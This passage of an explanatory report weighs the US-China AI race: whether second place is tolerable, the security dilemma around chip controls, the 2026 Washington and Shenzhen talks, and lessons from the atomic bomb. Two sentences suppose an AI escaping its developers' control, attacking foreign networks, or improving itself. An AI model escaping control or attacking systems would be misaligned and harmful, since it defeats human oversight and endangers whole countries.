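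A lead in models is hard to turn into military dominance for the same reason. Graylin argues that even if the United States built superintelligence first, it would have to use it in an all-out surprise attack before the advantage disappeared, and China would probably still retaliate. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, thinks countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent even against superintelligence. If he is right, a nuclear-armed country can come second and still protect its survival, which it values most.

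Anthropic expects advanced models to shorten research in chips, biotechnology and materials. If they do, a lead in AI would spread to other technologies, and China's strength in manufacturing would do less to offset a rival's lead. It would still count for something, because new factories take time to build.

Coming second can be dangerous even if no country wins decisively. A country could keep its nuclear deterrent and still suffer years of cyberattacks that it could not stop. Bessent makes a version of this argument when he calls an American lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. The danger is a good reason to invest in defences and stay near the frontier, but not to accept a large risk of catastrophe in order to come first.

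### How a precaution becomes a threat

In a security dilemma, a state takes steps to protect itself, a rival feels threatened and responds, and both end up less safe, even if neither wants a conflict. Chip controls are an example. American officials say they protect a lead that keeps the country safe, but China can see them as an attempt to hold it back, and can respond by building its own chip industry. American officials may then take the new factories as proof that China is racing.

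Graylin thinks the controls have sped up China's search for alternatives. Anthropic replies that China began its major chip programmes years before the controls existed. Both could be right, because a country that already wanted to make its own chips can work harder at it when its supply is threatened.

AI makes the security dilemma worse because outsiders find it hard to tell defence from attack. A model that finds software flaws can help a country repair its own systems or break into someone else's. Inspectors can count missiles, but Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is hard to count and that people often misjudge what it can do. Two governments could look at the same evidence and each conclude that it was falling behind.

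Talk of a race can help create one. In the stag hunt based on the RAND model, a country expects to do better by being cautious only if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to be cautious too. Suppose China puts the chance of American caution at 75%. Its expected payoff is then 4.75 from caution and 4.5 from speed, so it chooses caution. If speeches about winning the race lower its estimate to 60%, the payoffs become 4 and 4.2, and China speeds up. American officials can then say they were right about the race, even though the technology and the prize haven't changed.

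The researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which gain if fear of China leads to lighter regulation. Some people who repeat the story probably believe it.

Softer language alone would not end every race. If the shared danger were small and the prize large, as in a prisoner's dilemma, each country would speed up even if it trusted the other. And if China did have a secret programme, an American government that refused to discuss the possibility would be badly prepared. Talking about a race is most likely to create one if both countries would prefer to be cautious but neither is sure the other will be.

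### Talks in Washington and Shenzhen

The US and Chinese governments cooperated on AI in 2026 while competing over it. Xi Jinping visited Washington in September, and both sides announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next meeting due in November. They also agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, though it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

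The White House said the United States and China had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but Xinhua, China's state news agency, calls it AI throughout its report on the agreement, *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026).

An incident channel is useful even to countries that are racing. If an AI system escaped from an American company and attacked Chinese networks, a quick explanation from the US government might persuade China that the attack was not an act of war. Neither country would have to slow down to use the channel, and using it would not necessarily reveal how far either country's research had advanced. Agreeing to it is therefore weak evidence that either government values second place more highly.

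Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026), while Xi wanted AI to remain under human control. The next day Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. China's published account includes Xi's general remark about human control, which Xinhua reported in *Си Цзиньпин встретился с Д. Трампом в китайском городе Шэньчжэнь* (2026).

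Bessent's description leaves room for disagreement. He first spoke of "any military decisions", then said that AI should not act alone in "major military actions". Under the second version, a drone might still be allowed to choose its own targets in a small operation. Human involvement could also mean anything from approving each strike to switching the system on. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the agreement would work.

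An earlier promise was narrower but clearer. In November 2024, President Joe Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House included this in its written account of their meeting. Like the 2026 agreement, the promise did not provide for inspections, but a written promise gives each side something specific to point to if the other breaks it.

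The Shenzhen meeting also left the dispute over chips unresolved (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). The United States had announced its new limits on remote access only days earlier. So far, the two countries have agreed on ways to manage accidents and crises, but not on anything that would reduce either's chance of coming first.

Ten days before the Shenzhen meeting, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signers included France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) that they promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate". The text has no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States and China, the governments with the most power over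 leading developers, did not sign, and neither did Google or Meta.

### What the atomic bomb can and cannot show

The United States began building an atomic bomb largely because it feared that Germany would get one first. In late 1944 American investigators found documents in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project after learning that Germany had given up, but almost everyone else stayed. The United States tested its bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered.

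By then the Manhattan Project had other purposes, including ending the war with Japan and strengthening the United States against the Soviet Union. AI developers might likewise continue at full speed if China fell far behind, because they would still have investors, customers and one another to think about.

In August 1949, four years after the first American test, the Soviet Union became the second country to test an atomic bomb. Spies had helped it copy the American design. The United States had not used its monopoly to dominate the Soviet Union permanently, partly because it had few bombs at first and the Soviet army was very large. Second place was worth a great deal, since it gave the Soviet Union its own nuclear deterrent. But American success had also pushed Stalin to turn a small programme into an urgent one, and the arms race that followed put both countries in danger.

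The comparison has limits because governments built the bomb in secret and it had almost no commercial use, whereas private companies build frontier AI and sell it to the public. Followers can therefore learn from the leader without spies. The four largest AI investors also planned to spend about 2% of American economic output in 2026, compared with about 0.4% for the Manhattan Project in its most expensive year.

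Unlike a nuclear weapon, AI could design a better version of itself or escape its owners' control. A four-year lead in self-improving AI could therefore be far more decisive than the same lead in nuclear weapons. If the leader lost control of its AI, being second would offer no protection.

### Countries outside the top two

Most other countries cannot realistically hope to build the best AI, so the terms on which they can use someone else's matter most to them. Vashistha (2026) observes in *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race* that the rest of the world has little say in how companies build and test the technology.

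Some governments still try to compete. France has Mistral, and in 2025 South Korea chose five teams to develop national models. Their main aim is to avoid depending entirely on foreign developers, and a model somewhat behind the frontier may be good enough for that.

Most countries are customers, which can rent American models or download Chinese ones and run them on their own computers. Graylin says Chinese open models are becoming the usual starting point for national AI projects in developing countries. A government that has downloaded a model can keep using it even if relations with China worsen, though it still needs chips, updates and skilled staff. Customers also get better terms when they have more than one supplier, so these countries would lose a lot if either the United States or China won completely.

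A few countries supply things that the United States and China cannot easily replace. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Netherlands has never let it sell them to China. Taiwan makes the chips, and South Korea makes much of the memory they need. These countries could slow the race more than most treaties. So far, they have mostly used this power to support American controls on China, which widens the gap between the two instead of slowing both.

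Other countries host data centres. Malaysia profits from computers that serve Chinese companies, but the November rule shows how quickly the US government can change the terms of that business.

Countries have also tried to act as brokers, with mixed results. Britain persuaded the United States and China to sign a declaration on AI risks at Bletchley Park in 2023. At the Paris summit in February 2025, China signed the closing statement but the United States and Britain refused. Neither the United States nor China signed the Paris Call in 2026. A broker can bring rivals together and might supply neutral inspectors, but it has little to offer a government that does not want an agreement.

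Brokers would have more influence if they also controlled something the contenders needed. A group of countries could, for example, require safety tests before a company used their data centres or sold to their citizens. A country that tried this alone would probably lose the business to a neighbour.
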